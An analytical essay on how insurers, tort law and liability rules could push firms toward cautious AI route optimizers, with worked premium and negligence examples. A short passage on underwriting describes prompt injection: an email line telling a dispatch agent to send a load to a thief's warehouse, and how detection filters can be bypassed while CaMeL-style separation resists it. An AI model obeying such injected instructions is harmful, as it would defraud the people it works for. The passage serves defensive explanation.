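An insurer won't take 25% off the whole premium for a better router unless it expects claims to fall by about a quarter. That seems optimistic, because a router affects only some crashes. As Lockridge (2026) notes in *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*, other vehicles are usually at fault in crashes that involve trucks. It is more realistic to suppose that caution reduces premiums, direct losses and litigation costs by the same percentage. Together these cost the firm about $35.5 million a year, so it breaks even if they fall by 14%.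 If the efficiency loss is only $1 million, it breaks even at 3%. A good set of limits on hours, speeds and streets could plausibly achieve a 3% reduction, but a claim that it would achieve 14% would need strong evidence.

Small trucking firms have more to gain from a discount but less money for verification. Lockridge reports that premiums take nearly 5% of revenue at fleets with 5 to 25 trucks. A fleet with $3 million in revenue pays around $150,000, so a 25% discount would save it about $37,000. If caution costs 1% of revenue, or $30,000, the firm gains about $7,000, which would not pay for much of an audit. The firm would need routing software that the seller or an insurer had already tested for many customers.

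### When insurers refuse cover

A discount can never be worth more than the premium. In the starting case, even free insurance would save only $2 million, while caution costs $5 million. An insurer can put much more than that at stake by making a safety measure a condition of cover and refusing to insure, or to pay claims, without it.

Suppose the illustrative firm makes a profit of $20 million a year, half of it from customers who require their suppliers to carry liability insurance. If no insurer will cover the strong optimizer, the firm loses $10 million a year by using it. It also saves the $2 million premium but has to pay claims itself, and over time these roughly cancel out if the insurer priced the policy fairly. Using the strong optimizer therefore means giving up $10 million of profit to gain $5 million in efficiency, so the firm should buy the cautious system even if it expects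 no disaster. With the cautious system, it still keeps $20 million of the savings from optimization.

A company has even more to lose where the law requires insurance. Federal rules require American truckers to carry liability cover (Truckers News, *ATRI study finds insurance rates up 18.6% while crash rates down 2.6%*, 2026). A carrier that lost its cover and could not arrange an approved alternative would have to stop operating, so its entire profit would depend on meeting the insurer's conditions. AI companies face a similar commercial pressure, because liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large business customers, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

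But a refusal has this effect only if the firm can't get coverage from another insurer. If a second insurer covers the strong optimizer for $4 million, twice the original premium, the firm pays $2 million more and keeps the $5 million in efficiency. The second insurer would have to charge more than $7 million to make the cautious system more profitable. A condition that lets the insurer reject a claim is also a weaker incentive than a refusal, because the firm keeps the customers who require it to have insurance and pays only if something goes wrong.

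Conditions can also cost too much to be worth imposing. Xu and colleagues simulated a portfolio of jobs done by AI agents and calculated how many were worth insuring after counting expected claims, the capital an insurer must hold against extreme losses, the cost of controls and the value of the job to the customer. When capital was expensive, well-chosen controls such as human review raised the share of insurable jobs from 51.5% to 67.5%. When capital cost nothing, controls lowered the share from 100% to 91.6%, because they cost more than they saved. On real records of coding work, controls raised the share only from 83.6% to 83.9% when capital was expensive. Both tests used assumptions about the severity of losses based on public incidents, since insurers have published no claims history for AI agents.

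### Owners, managers and reputation

The decision rule treats a 1% chance of losing $450 million as a cost of $4.5 million. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, assumes that firms typically think this way. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies have reason to do so, but a family with all its wealth in one trucking company may not. If the family dreads the loss as much as a risk-neutral owner would dread losing twice as much, the cautious system needs to cut the chance of that loss by only half a percentage point to repay the lost efficiency. A firm with only $100 million to lose would need a cut of 4.5 points, because it cannot pay the rest of the damages.

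Fear of bankruptcy can make a firm more careful or less. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits if the firm fails. Firms may take more care than the expected losses justify when an accident is the most likely cause of failure, but they take less when the most likely cause is poor profits. Many truckers are more likely to fail from poor profits. ATRI found that average operating margins for carriers of full truckloads were below 1% in 2025, so an average carrier would make a loss if its operating costs rose by 1%. The largest fleets had higher margins and could better afford the increase.

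Managers may care even less about rare disasters than owners do. If a manager expects to stay for four years, cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point has only about a 4% chance of preventing a disaster in that time, while the efficiency loss will reduce reported profits by $20 million. Trout argues that insurers can correct for this by bringing future costs forward as higher premiums, which a manager has to explain now. In trucking, insurance costs are large enough to get managers' attention. The ten largest listed American carriers spent $1.53 billion on insurance in 2025, against combined net profits of $2.2 billion, according to CCJ's *Skyrocketing insurance costs put the brakes on big trucking profits*. The illustrative firm's premium is only $2 million, so its manager would have much less reason to care.

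Damage to a firm's reputation adds to the retained loss, because a liability policy doesn't cover the revenue lost when customers leave after an accident. If the disaster also cost the firm $50 million in business, the retained loss would be $500 million and the cut needed would fall from 1 point to 0.9. Trout expects customers to punish accidents mainly when the product harms them, and much less when it harms outsiders. A shipper will notice if a carrier keeps damaging its goods, but may never hear that the same carrier's trucks have injured cyclists. The carrier's costs from those injuries depend much more on whether the cyclists can win in court.

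## How tort law affects the choice of optimizer

Suppose the trucking company's router sends a heavy truck down the school street as classes end, and the truck hits a cyclist. Her injuries and lost earnings come to $7 million. The street was a shortcut, and nobody had programmed the router to avoid schools. The cyclist can sue the trucking company, the supplier of the router, or both. Her claim falls under tort law, which covers harm even between people who have no contract.

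An employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong, so if the driver was looking at a phone, the cyclist may never need to mention the router. The same rule doesn't extend to software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system is property in law, so nobody can sue it, and that its independence can make it harder to connect the harm to a human decision. If the driver drove carefully, the cyclist has to show that people at the company were careless in how they chose, set up or supervised the router.

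### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The best-known test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Men from a tug had tied her badly. But her own attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard to raise the alarm, nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Judge Learned Hand compared the probability $P$ of an accident, the loss $L$ it would cause, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

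$$B < P \times L.$$

Hand's $B$ is the cost of taking care, not the insured business in the earlier decision rule. The court decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of its own loss.

Suppose keeping heavy trucks off the school street for an hour a day costs the trucking company $4,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $7 million crash by one in 1,000. The precaution saves an expected $7,000 a year, so the company would be negligent to leave it out. If it cost $10,000 a year, leaving it out would be reasonable.

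The cyclist's lawyer will want to argue only about that one street. The cautious system in the break-even example costs $5 million a year, so it would have to prevent about five $7 million crashes every seven years before a firm would be negligent for not using it. A limit on one street costs much less, so it would have to prevent very little harm to meet the same test. Once suppliers offer a school-hours setting for almost nothing, a company that leaves it off will struggle to defend itself.

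However, negligence gives a firm no reason to do more than take reasonable care. If the company has closed the school street and set sensible limits on hours, and a careful driver then hits someone on another road, the victim probably gets nothing. Courts also tend to look for the particular precaution that would have prevented the accident, and are unlikely to ask whether the company should have let its program compare 1,000 plans instead of 100,000. The crash is easy to foresee, but it's hard for a victim to name a precaution against a shortcut nobody had thought of.

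### When the rest of the industry does without

The trucking company may reply that hardly any carrier uses a cautious router, but Hand (1932) rejected a similar defence in *The Tj Hooper*, 15 years before the barge case. In March 1928, two tugs were each towing coal barges up the New Jersey coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter, after at least three of their captains had received the morning's radio forecast. The two tugs got no forecasts because their owner didn't supply radios and the captains' own sets were broken. Only one shipping line routinely equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

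The radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale, and Hand concluded that prudent captains would have sheltered if they had heard the evening forecast. A filter that keeps trucks away from schools could meet the same conditions today. A verified router does not yet meet them because it exists mainly in research projects, and a quantilizer that gives up 60% of the savings is not cheap. Hand also relied on the fact that some captains did take shelter. The first few carriers to adopt a safety limit would provide similar evidence against the others, so the legal risk of not using one should grow as more firms adopt it.

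### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. The company therefore has reason to compare costs and probabilities itself, and the court no longer has to. If the school-street limit cost $4,000, the company would add it, since the limit saves $7,000 in expected damages. If it cost $10,000, the company would skip it and pay for the occasional crash. The company would also consider precautions that no court would think to examine, such as running a weaker search. Strict liability therefore suits mild optimization better than negligence does, because mild optimization mainly protects against harms that nobody listed.

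Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, count it as an advantage of liability in general that companies can choose their own precautions, because they usually know more than regulators about which ones work.

American courts mostly reserve strict liability for defective products and abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and ordinary trucking falls into neither category. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would apply strict liability to developers of the most powerful AI systems when those systems cause catastrophic harm, but a delivery router would fall well outside its scope.

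### The supplier and the alternative design

The cyclist can argue that the supplier is liable because the router was a defective product. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative must have been feasible when the supplier sold the router, and it must have been able to prevent or reduce the cyclist's injury without making the router much more expensive or much less useful.

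A quantilizer would very probably have prevented the crash, because it would rarely have chosen the school street. But the supplier could tell the jury that this design would take away more than half of every customer's savings on every route. The cyclist has a better case if she proposes the same router with a list of school streets and closing times as the alternative design. If the supplier already sells that list as an optional extra, she hardly needs an expert to prove that it was feasible.

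A cautious system is most likely to count as a reasonable alternative when it differs from the strong one by a few cheap limits. A supplier that offers a cautious version also creates evidence against its strong one.

The cyclist may first have to persuade the court that a router is a product. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as tangible property. Courts have started to extend product liability beyond tangible property. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

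### The European rules from December 2026

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect no matter how careful the manufacturer was. The rules apply to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

A firm that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) advises small businesses that merely using software internally doesn't make them manufacturers. That seems right for a trucking company that buys its routing software. But a company that builds its own, or has AlphaEvolve rewrite its routing program, as FM Logistic did, is probably a manufacturer under the Directive's definition. So is a firm that substantially modifies purchased routing software outside the supplier's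 control, perhaps by removing its safety limits.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The cyclist could claim for her injuries and her bicycle, but a business could not claim for ruined stock or, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, for money that an AI agent lost.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect by itself, so the cyclist would have to do more than point to a competitor's cautious router. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could hurt the suppliers of cautious systems. If a supplier sells a filter to keep trucks away from schools and the filter fails because its map is out of date, that failure helps to prove a defect. The supplier of an unfiltered router doesn't face this argument because it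 made no such promise.

The cyclist gets the most help with evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant records, with some protection for trade secrets. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that it is likely. The supplier can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might excuse a new kind of optimizer failure. It can't use that defence in Finland, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

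Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and knew of no public progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, while Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December.

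A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have mattered more to a trucking company that bought its router. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault and causation easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims against users, and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed. For now, the cyclist's claim against the trucking company depends on national law. In Germany she would not have to prove fault, because the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable for injuries it causes, up to a limit.

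### Laws and bills in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability, so an American cyclist would rely on state law. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

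The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply to operational optimizers because it covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist decisions. It would allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Firms using a system could be liable if they misused it or modified it without authorization, but could seek dismissal from the case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The bill would therefore put more pressure on the supplier to build a cautious router and could leave the trucking company with less reason to buy one. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

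Other proposals focus more on general AI models. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy on hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft from Representative Trahan that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers. The draft Trump America AI Act is broader and would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By contrast, a federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum warns Congress against open-ended liability. Because these proposals differ so much, a firm choosing a router now has to plan around existing state law.

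### Firms that cannot pay

Liability can influence a firm only through money the firm has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. Suppose a small carrier has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $30 million crash and can halve it by spending $20,000 a year. The precaution saves an expected $30,000 a year, so by Hand's formula the carrier should take it. But if the carrier has only $5 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so under strict liability the precaution saves it an expected $5,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

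Under strict liability, the carrier would need more than $20 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence it would need only $10 million, because a carrier that takes reasonable care isn't liable for the half of the risk that remains. Negligence can therefore motivate some firms with too few assets for strict liability to work, although a fleet with $3 million in revenue would probably fall short of both thresholds. Larger firms can similarly limit the assets they have at stake by giving risky routes to small subcontractors.

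The router's supplier may be a start-up with few assets. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that some disasters would cause more damage than any firm could pay for, and he suggests punitive damages in smaller, related cases as a partial answer.

### Harms without a traceable cause

Suppose a tighter timetable raises the number of crashes at a carrier from 100 to 130 a year. The timetable caused 30 of the 130 crashes, or 23%, but nobody can tell which 30. A victim generally has to show that the timetable more likely than not caused her own crash, so on these figures no victim can hold the carrier liable for the timetable. If crashes rose to 210 instead, the timetable would account for 52% of them, and all 210 victims might succeed if the court accepted the statistics. The carrier would pay too little in the first case and too much in the second. Harms such as fatigue and disturbed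 sleep are even harder to trace to routing software.

Legal scholars disagree about how much AI adds to this problem. Mukherjee and Chang think that a system's autonomy makes it harder to tell what caused the harm and what the owner could have foreseen. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes that unpredictability makes causation impossible to prove. In a case like the cyclist's, Herbosch seems closer to the truth. If the company kept that day's orders and the version of the software, an expert could rerun the router with the school limit switched on and see whether the truck would have taken another street, which can't be done with a human dispatcher.

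The company might prefer not to keep those records, because the European disclosure rule covers only evidence that a defendant has. A firm that never logged its router's decisions has less to disclose. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove may still help the victim, but it applies only to product claims, not to claims that a user was careless.

### Contracts that limit the supplier's share

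Suppose the router costs $300,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the cyclist wins $7 million from the trucking company, the company can recover at most $300,000 from the supplier, about 4% of the award. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses from its AI agent. The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such terms for developers of frontier AI.

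The contract doesn't stop the cyclist from suing the supplier, because she never signed it. The European Directive also expressly forbids suppliers to limit by contract what they owe an injured person. But she may find it simpler to sue only the trucking company, which owns the truck and carries insurance.

Weil and Arnold would give businesses wide freedom to divide liability among themselves, except liability for harm to outsiders. There is a good argument for this when the trucking company chooses the router's limits, because the company can then do the most to prevent a crash. If it bears the loss, it also has reason to pay extra for a cautious router. But the supplier knows far more about how the router behaves. A buyer that can't tell a cautious router from an aggressive one won't pay more for it, and the cap on the supplier's liability leaves the supplier little other reason to build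 one.

### Writing down an accepted risk

The documentation for a cautious system often states how much risk its owner accepts. A verified routing system's specification might allow a small chance that a driver exceeds the legal hours. A quantilizer's guarantee would look worse in court, since it may permit ten times as much harm as human dispatchers cause. If a driver injured a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer would use either document as evidence.

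In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors to six people burned when a car's fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had seen an internal memo that put the cost of deaths from such fires at $2.40 per car. (The judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.) The economist W. Kip Viscusi studied how jurors react to such calculations by giving hypothetical lawsuits over car defects to several hundred people eligible for jury service. He reported in 2000 that they punished firms more harshly for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A firm that placed a higher value on each life could even pay more. Hand's formula requires a very similar comparison, so a jury can penalize a firm for doing the analysis that reasonable care requires.

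This gives managers a reason to choose a strong optimizer and avoid asking how dangerous it is. But a strong optimizer leaves a written record too. Its score shows what the company chose to count, and a lawyer could point out that the company penalized late parcels but not injuries. Viscusi's experiments did not compare a firm that had set a safety limit with one whose software ignored safety, and jurors might well think the second was worse.

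The company can also reduce the danger by choosing its limits carefully. A rule that drivers stop an hour before the legal driving limit should sound better to a jury than a calculation of what each death would cost, and an outside certificate might also help. In Europe, judges decide most civil cases and punitive damages are rare, so the penalty should be smaller. But Reed Smith expects the Directive to give claimants there much more access to internal records, including messages from company lawyers in countries where those aren't privileged.

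### When caution causes the harm

A slower schedule can injure people too. Suppose a hospital uses a cautious optimizer that leaves longer gaps between operations. It prevents two serious injuries a year from rushed preparation but delays 500 patients, 1% of whom become seriously worse while they wait. The hospital has caused five injuries to prevent two, and those five patients may sue over the delay. In Hand's formula, the harm from delay is part of the burden of the precaution, so the longer gaps are not reasonable care. Hand wrote in the barge case that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", recognizing that precautions have limits.

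Liability puts more pressure on some slow firms than on others. A shop that loses sales because a truck arrived late can usually claim only what its contract allows, since tort law rarely compensates purely financial losses. The threat of lawsuits therefore pushes the trucking company towards caution. A hospital can be sued for acting too slowly as well as for taking too many risks, although a patient who sues over a delay must still prove that earlier treatment would have helped. Weil and Arnold think excessive litigation is most worrying in healthcare, where patients often suffer harm even when staff have done everything properly. The hospital could face lawsuits with either scheduler, and the number of lawsuits would be a poor guide to which one was safer.

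## How insurers could reward cautious systems

If lawsuits are a poor guide to safety, an insurer needs other ways to learn about a system before offering a discount. Underwriting means deciding whom to insure, at what price and on what conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes a version of it for AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight. The trucking company's router does a narrower job than most agents, but an underwriter could assess it in much the same way. Trout, the paper's lead author, works for a company that sells both AI insurance and a certification standard for agents, and would gain if insurers adopted the testing the paper recommends.

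### The application and the tests

The trucking company would first fill in an application. The underwriter would ask about the company's revenue and customers, but also whether the router only recommends routes or sends them straight to drivers, who checks the routes, and how often dispatchers override them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests asking about fallback systems, near-miss reports and version control, which records every change to the software. A company with a cautious router could explain the router's cap on driving hours and what the router does when no route meets it.

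Applicants often answer such forms wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and a yearly form goes out of date when the software changes every month. The paper therefore recommends four kinds of test. Benchmarks give many systems the same tasks so that underwriters can compare scores. Performance evaluations test one system in the conditions it will face. In red teaming, testers try to cause the worst failures they can, and in chaos testing they introduce faults to see whether the damage spreads.

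A performance evaluation of the router could replay last year's orders and count the plans that send heavy trucks past schools. Red teamers could invent orders that make the school street an especially useful shortcut. A chaos test could delete the school data from the map and check whether the router stops or carries on. The underwriter would probably learn more from the last two, because a strong router and a cautious one may produce equally safe plans on ordinary days. But testers look for hazards they have thought of, so these tests are better at confirming a specific limit than at measuring protection against harms nobody listed.

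### The pricing formula

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a schematic formula for the premium:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{system}\times\text{sector}\times\text{accumulation}}{1-\text{profit margin}}$$

Insurers can calculate expected loss by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. Severity is what an incident costs. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including similar ones that people caused, and use red teaming to judge the worst case. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Performance evaluations can provide a rough figure until insurers have enough claims to calculate one. Exposure is the amount of use, which the paper proposes measuring directly rather than inferring from a firm's revenue.

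The next three factors adjust that loss. The system factor reflects the design of the AI and its safeguards, and the sector factor reflects how much harm an error can do in that sector. The third is a loading for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Dividing the result by one minus the profit margin adds the insurer's profit.

Suppose the trucking company drives 20 million miles a year and has one claim every 2 million miles, with an average claim of $200,000. Its expected annual loss is $2 million. With a system factor of 1, a sector factor of 1.2, an accumulation loading of 1.05 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $2.8 million.

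Caution could lower this premium in three ways. If tests convince the insurer that the cautious router causes 10% fewer crashes, the probability and the premium both fall by 10%. If lower speeds make crashes less serious, the severity falls. The insurer could also lower the system factor through feature rating, which means adjusting a premium for observed properties of the insured system. It might set the factor at 0.75 for a router with firm limits on hours and streets, even if it couldn't say exactly how many crashes those limits prevent. That would save the company $700,000 a year. Property insurers in fire-prone areas already adjust premiums for the slope of the land, the wind and the brush around a house.

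An underwriter who uses all three must avoid counting the same improvement twice. If the limits prevent a quarter of crashes, and the underwriter cuts both the probability and the system factor by a quarter, the premium falls by 44% while claims fall by only 25%, so the insurer would lose money on its safest customers.

Making the worst crash less severe earns a discount only if it reduces what the insurer would pay, which is capped at the policy limit. If caution reduces the cost of that crash from $60 million to $30 million, an insurer with a $5 million limit still pays $5 million. The benefit goes to the company, which pays losses above the limit, or to victims whom it could not have paid in full.

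Within the limit, though, preventing bad years can be worth more than preventing the same amount of ordinary loss. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, use a formula that charges for bad years separately:

$$\Pi = (1+\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[C] + r\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}[C]-\mathbb{E}[C]\big).$$

Here $C$ is what the insurer pays out in a year, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average payout in the worst 5% of years. The loading $\mu$ covers expenses and profit, and $r$ is the yearly cost of capital the insurer holds in case of a bad year. In this example, $\mu$ is set at 0.15 and $r$ at 6%.

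With those values, a fleet with expected claims of $2 million and average claims of $12 million in its worst years would pay a premium of $2.9 million. Suppose a cautious router lowers these claims to $1.9 million and $8 million. Expected claims fall by 5%, but the premium falls by 12%, to about $2.55 million. A system that mainly prevents disasters could therefore earn a larger discount than its effect on average claims would suggest, if the insurer can estimate how bad the worst years would be.

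### Guarantees and filters

An underwriter also has to decide how much credit each safeguard deserves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses the example of prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that an AI agent reads. An email to the trucking company might contain a line telling its dispatch agent to send a load to a thief's warehouse. Some defences look for signs of such an attack, but an inventive enough attacker can get past them. A defence called CaMeL separates the flow of instructions from the flow of data, so text in an email can't change the agent's plan. This guarantee is deterministic, so it holds every time within its scope.

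The paper argues that insurers should charge less for a system with the second kind of defence, though it says such strict controls may be excessive in low-risk businesses. CaMeL would not keep a router off the school street, because it defends against attackers and a router can choose that street without one. But routers can have the same two kinds of safeguard. The strict kind might make it impossible for the program to issue a route on a closed street, while the other might use a model to score each route for danger and block those that seem too dangerous.

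Suppose the second program blocks 990 of 1,000 dangerous routes in a test. With a strong optimizer, it could remove much less than 99% of the danger, because the optimizer will keep choosing any of the ten missed routes that are cheap. The optimizer's search has much the same effect as an inventive attacker, even though it isn't trying to fool the filter. A firm ban works however many routes the optimizer compares, provided the map is right. Underwriters therefore have good reason to offer more for a ban than for a filter, and to test any filter together with the optimizer it has to restrain.

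### How large existing discounts are

The 40% figure used earlier comes from nuclear insurance, where insurers have varied premiums by up to about that much based on engineering safety reports. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, such as good backups and logins that need more than a password.

The paper attributes the nuclear figure to Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023), a history of how the federal government, insurers and power companies have shared nuclear risk since the 1950s. For the cyber figure, it cites 2019 articles by Panda and colleagues on auditing discounts after an incident and by Romanosky and colleagues on how insurers price cyber policies. It also cites a notice from the insurer Coalition about credits for customers who use a security-monitoring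 service.

A differential of 40% may mean a discount of less than 40%. If the safest plant pays $75, an average plant $100 and the worst $125, the safest pays 40% less than the worst but only 25% less than the average. Both figures are also maximums, and neither comes from insuring an optimizer. The discounts of 25% and 40% in the break-even example are therefore closer to a best case than to what the trucking company should expect.

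### Pricing from records of what the system did

Xu and colleagues would base the price on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions. They price each "episode", meaning one customer, one task and its trace. Fixed rules sort the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and paying, and score each action on five properties: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. The difficulty of reversal multiplies the other properties, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

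The rules then combine the scores, with extra weight on the worst actions, and use the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate the chance and size of a claim. The premium is the expected claim plus a loading and a charge for the worst 5% of losses. No language model judges the agent's behaviour, so the customer and the insurer can inspect every assumption.

Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated episodes for four types of customer. A single flat price for the product was off by an average of $17,700 per episode, while the price based on traces was off by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left and the flat price rose, which is adverse selection. An expert review left 295 of 300 of the rules' judgements unchanged. But the simulated losses came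 from the same rules, so the $569 error mainly shows that the price follows the rules. Only real claims could show whether the rules are right. Xu and colleagues offer their results as a comparison of policies, not as rates that an insurer could charge.

The second finding, which matters more for safety, is that more accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. Those losses fell when the same scores also triggered a safeguard before the agent acted, such as a human review. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, this reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. It required a review in 18.8% of episodes, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same protection. The simulation did not include the possibility that a customer facing a higher premium may buy a more cautious system, which is the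 response that could make a price useful for safety.

The method works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks and limited permissions, such as a router. Without such a role, an agent's past behavior is a poor guide to its future behavior. Xu and colleagues exclude systems that keep improving themselves. If the trucking company had AlphaEvolve rewrite its router once and then froze the program, traces from January would still help predict its behavior in December, but they might not if AlphaEvolve rewrote the program every week.

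### Loosening the limits after buying the policy

Suppose the trucking company gets its discount in January and removes the cap on driving hours in March because deliveries are running late. The cap costs $100,000 a year and prevents $250,000 of expected losses, of which the insurer would have paid 80%. If the premium stays the same, removing the cap saves the company $100,000 and adds only $50,000 to its retained losses. In this example of moral hazard, the company gains $50,000 and the insurer loses $200,000.

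The economist Shavell showed in 1979 that insurers can keep policyholders careful in two ways. They can observe how much care a policyholder takes and set the premium accordingly, or they can leave the policyholder to bear part of the loss.

Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model the case in which the insurer sees an AI company's losses but not its effort. The insurer chooses a premium and the share $\rho$ of each loss that it will cover. It has to make the policy good enough for the company to buy, and it knows that the company will then choose whatever level of effort suits itself. If the company cares only about average costs, it will keep a precaution that costs $c$ and prevents expected losses of $\Delta L$ when

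$$(1-\rho)\,\Delta L > c.$$

The trucking company would therefore keep its cap if it had to bear more than 40% of its losses. If the cap cost $200,000, the company would have to bear more than 80%, and a policy that covers less than a fifth of each loss is hardly worth buying. An ordinary deductible also gives the company little reason to prevent serious crashes, since a $50,000 deductible is only 1% of a $5 million loss. Making firms bear part of their losses can keep them from dropping cheap precautions against common accidents, but it works poorly when the precautions are expensive and the accidents are rare.

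Observation works better, if the insurer is able to do it. If the insurer notices in March that the company has removed the cap and adds $200,000 to the premium, the company faces the full $250,000 cost of removing it and has reason to put it back.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes several ways insurers could check how customers run their AI systems. Cloud companies and AI providers could report how much a customer uses a model, which version it runs, which safeguards it has switched on and how often they block a request. Insurers could repeat their technical tests every quarter and audit the whole system every year. A customer that failed a test or audit would get time to fix the problem before the insurer raised the premium or declined to renew.

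For a router, the most important facts are the limits and weights in the company's own settings, which an outside AI provider may never see. The insurer would need access to the version history, or an automatic notice whenever someone changes a limit. Neither would reveal every change in risk, such as a new school that nobody has added to the map.

The insurer can also ask for a warranty, a promise in the contract that the company will keep the cap in place. If the company breaks it, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. A warranty costs little to enforce because the insurer needs to investigate only after a crash, but a manager who thinks a crash is unlikely may ignore it for the same reason. If the insurer refuses to pay, the company may also be unable to pay an injured cyclist.

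### Making a setting a condition of cover

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose a stricter arrangement for AI that sorts cases into two groups, such as mammograms that need follow-up and those that don't. The AI gives each mammogram a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a patient is called back. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. The insurer would require the threshold that minimizes the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios.

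To make this enforceable, the AI's supplier would digitally sign its settings, log the score and threshold for every decision, and accept audits. The supplier could still change the threshold, but the policy would not cover claims from decisions made at the new one.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki tested the idea on a simulated screening service with 50,000 examinations a year. Only 0.8% of the women screened have cancer, so an AI tuned for accuracy does well by calling almost everyone healthy. It flags one examination in 10,000 and finds about 1% of the cancers. With the insurer's threshold, it flags 15.9% of examinations and finds about 67% of the cancers. Losses in the worst scenarios were 77% higher with the accuracy threshold than with the insurer's. At a clinic for women with symptoms or abnormal results, they were almost four times as high with the accuracy threshold.

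But the condition did not help every firm. On a measure that includes a charge for capital held against bad years, the clinic's supplier gained about $10.5 million a year by giving up the accuracy threshold and buying insurance. A screening firm that had already minimized its average costs lost about $900,000, because the stricter threshold produced many more false alarms and liability insurance doesn't pay for the follow-up tests.

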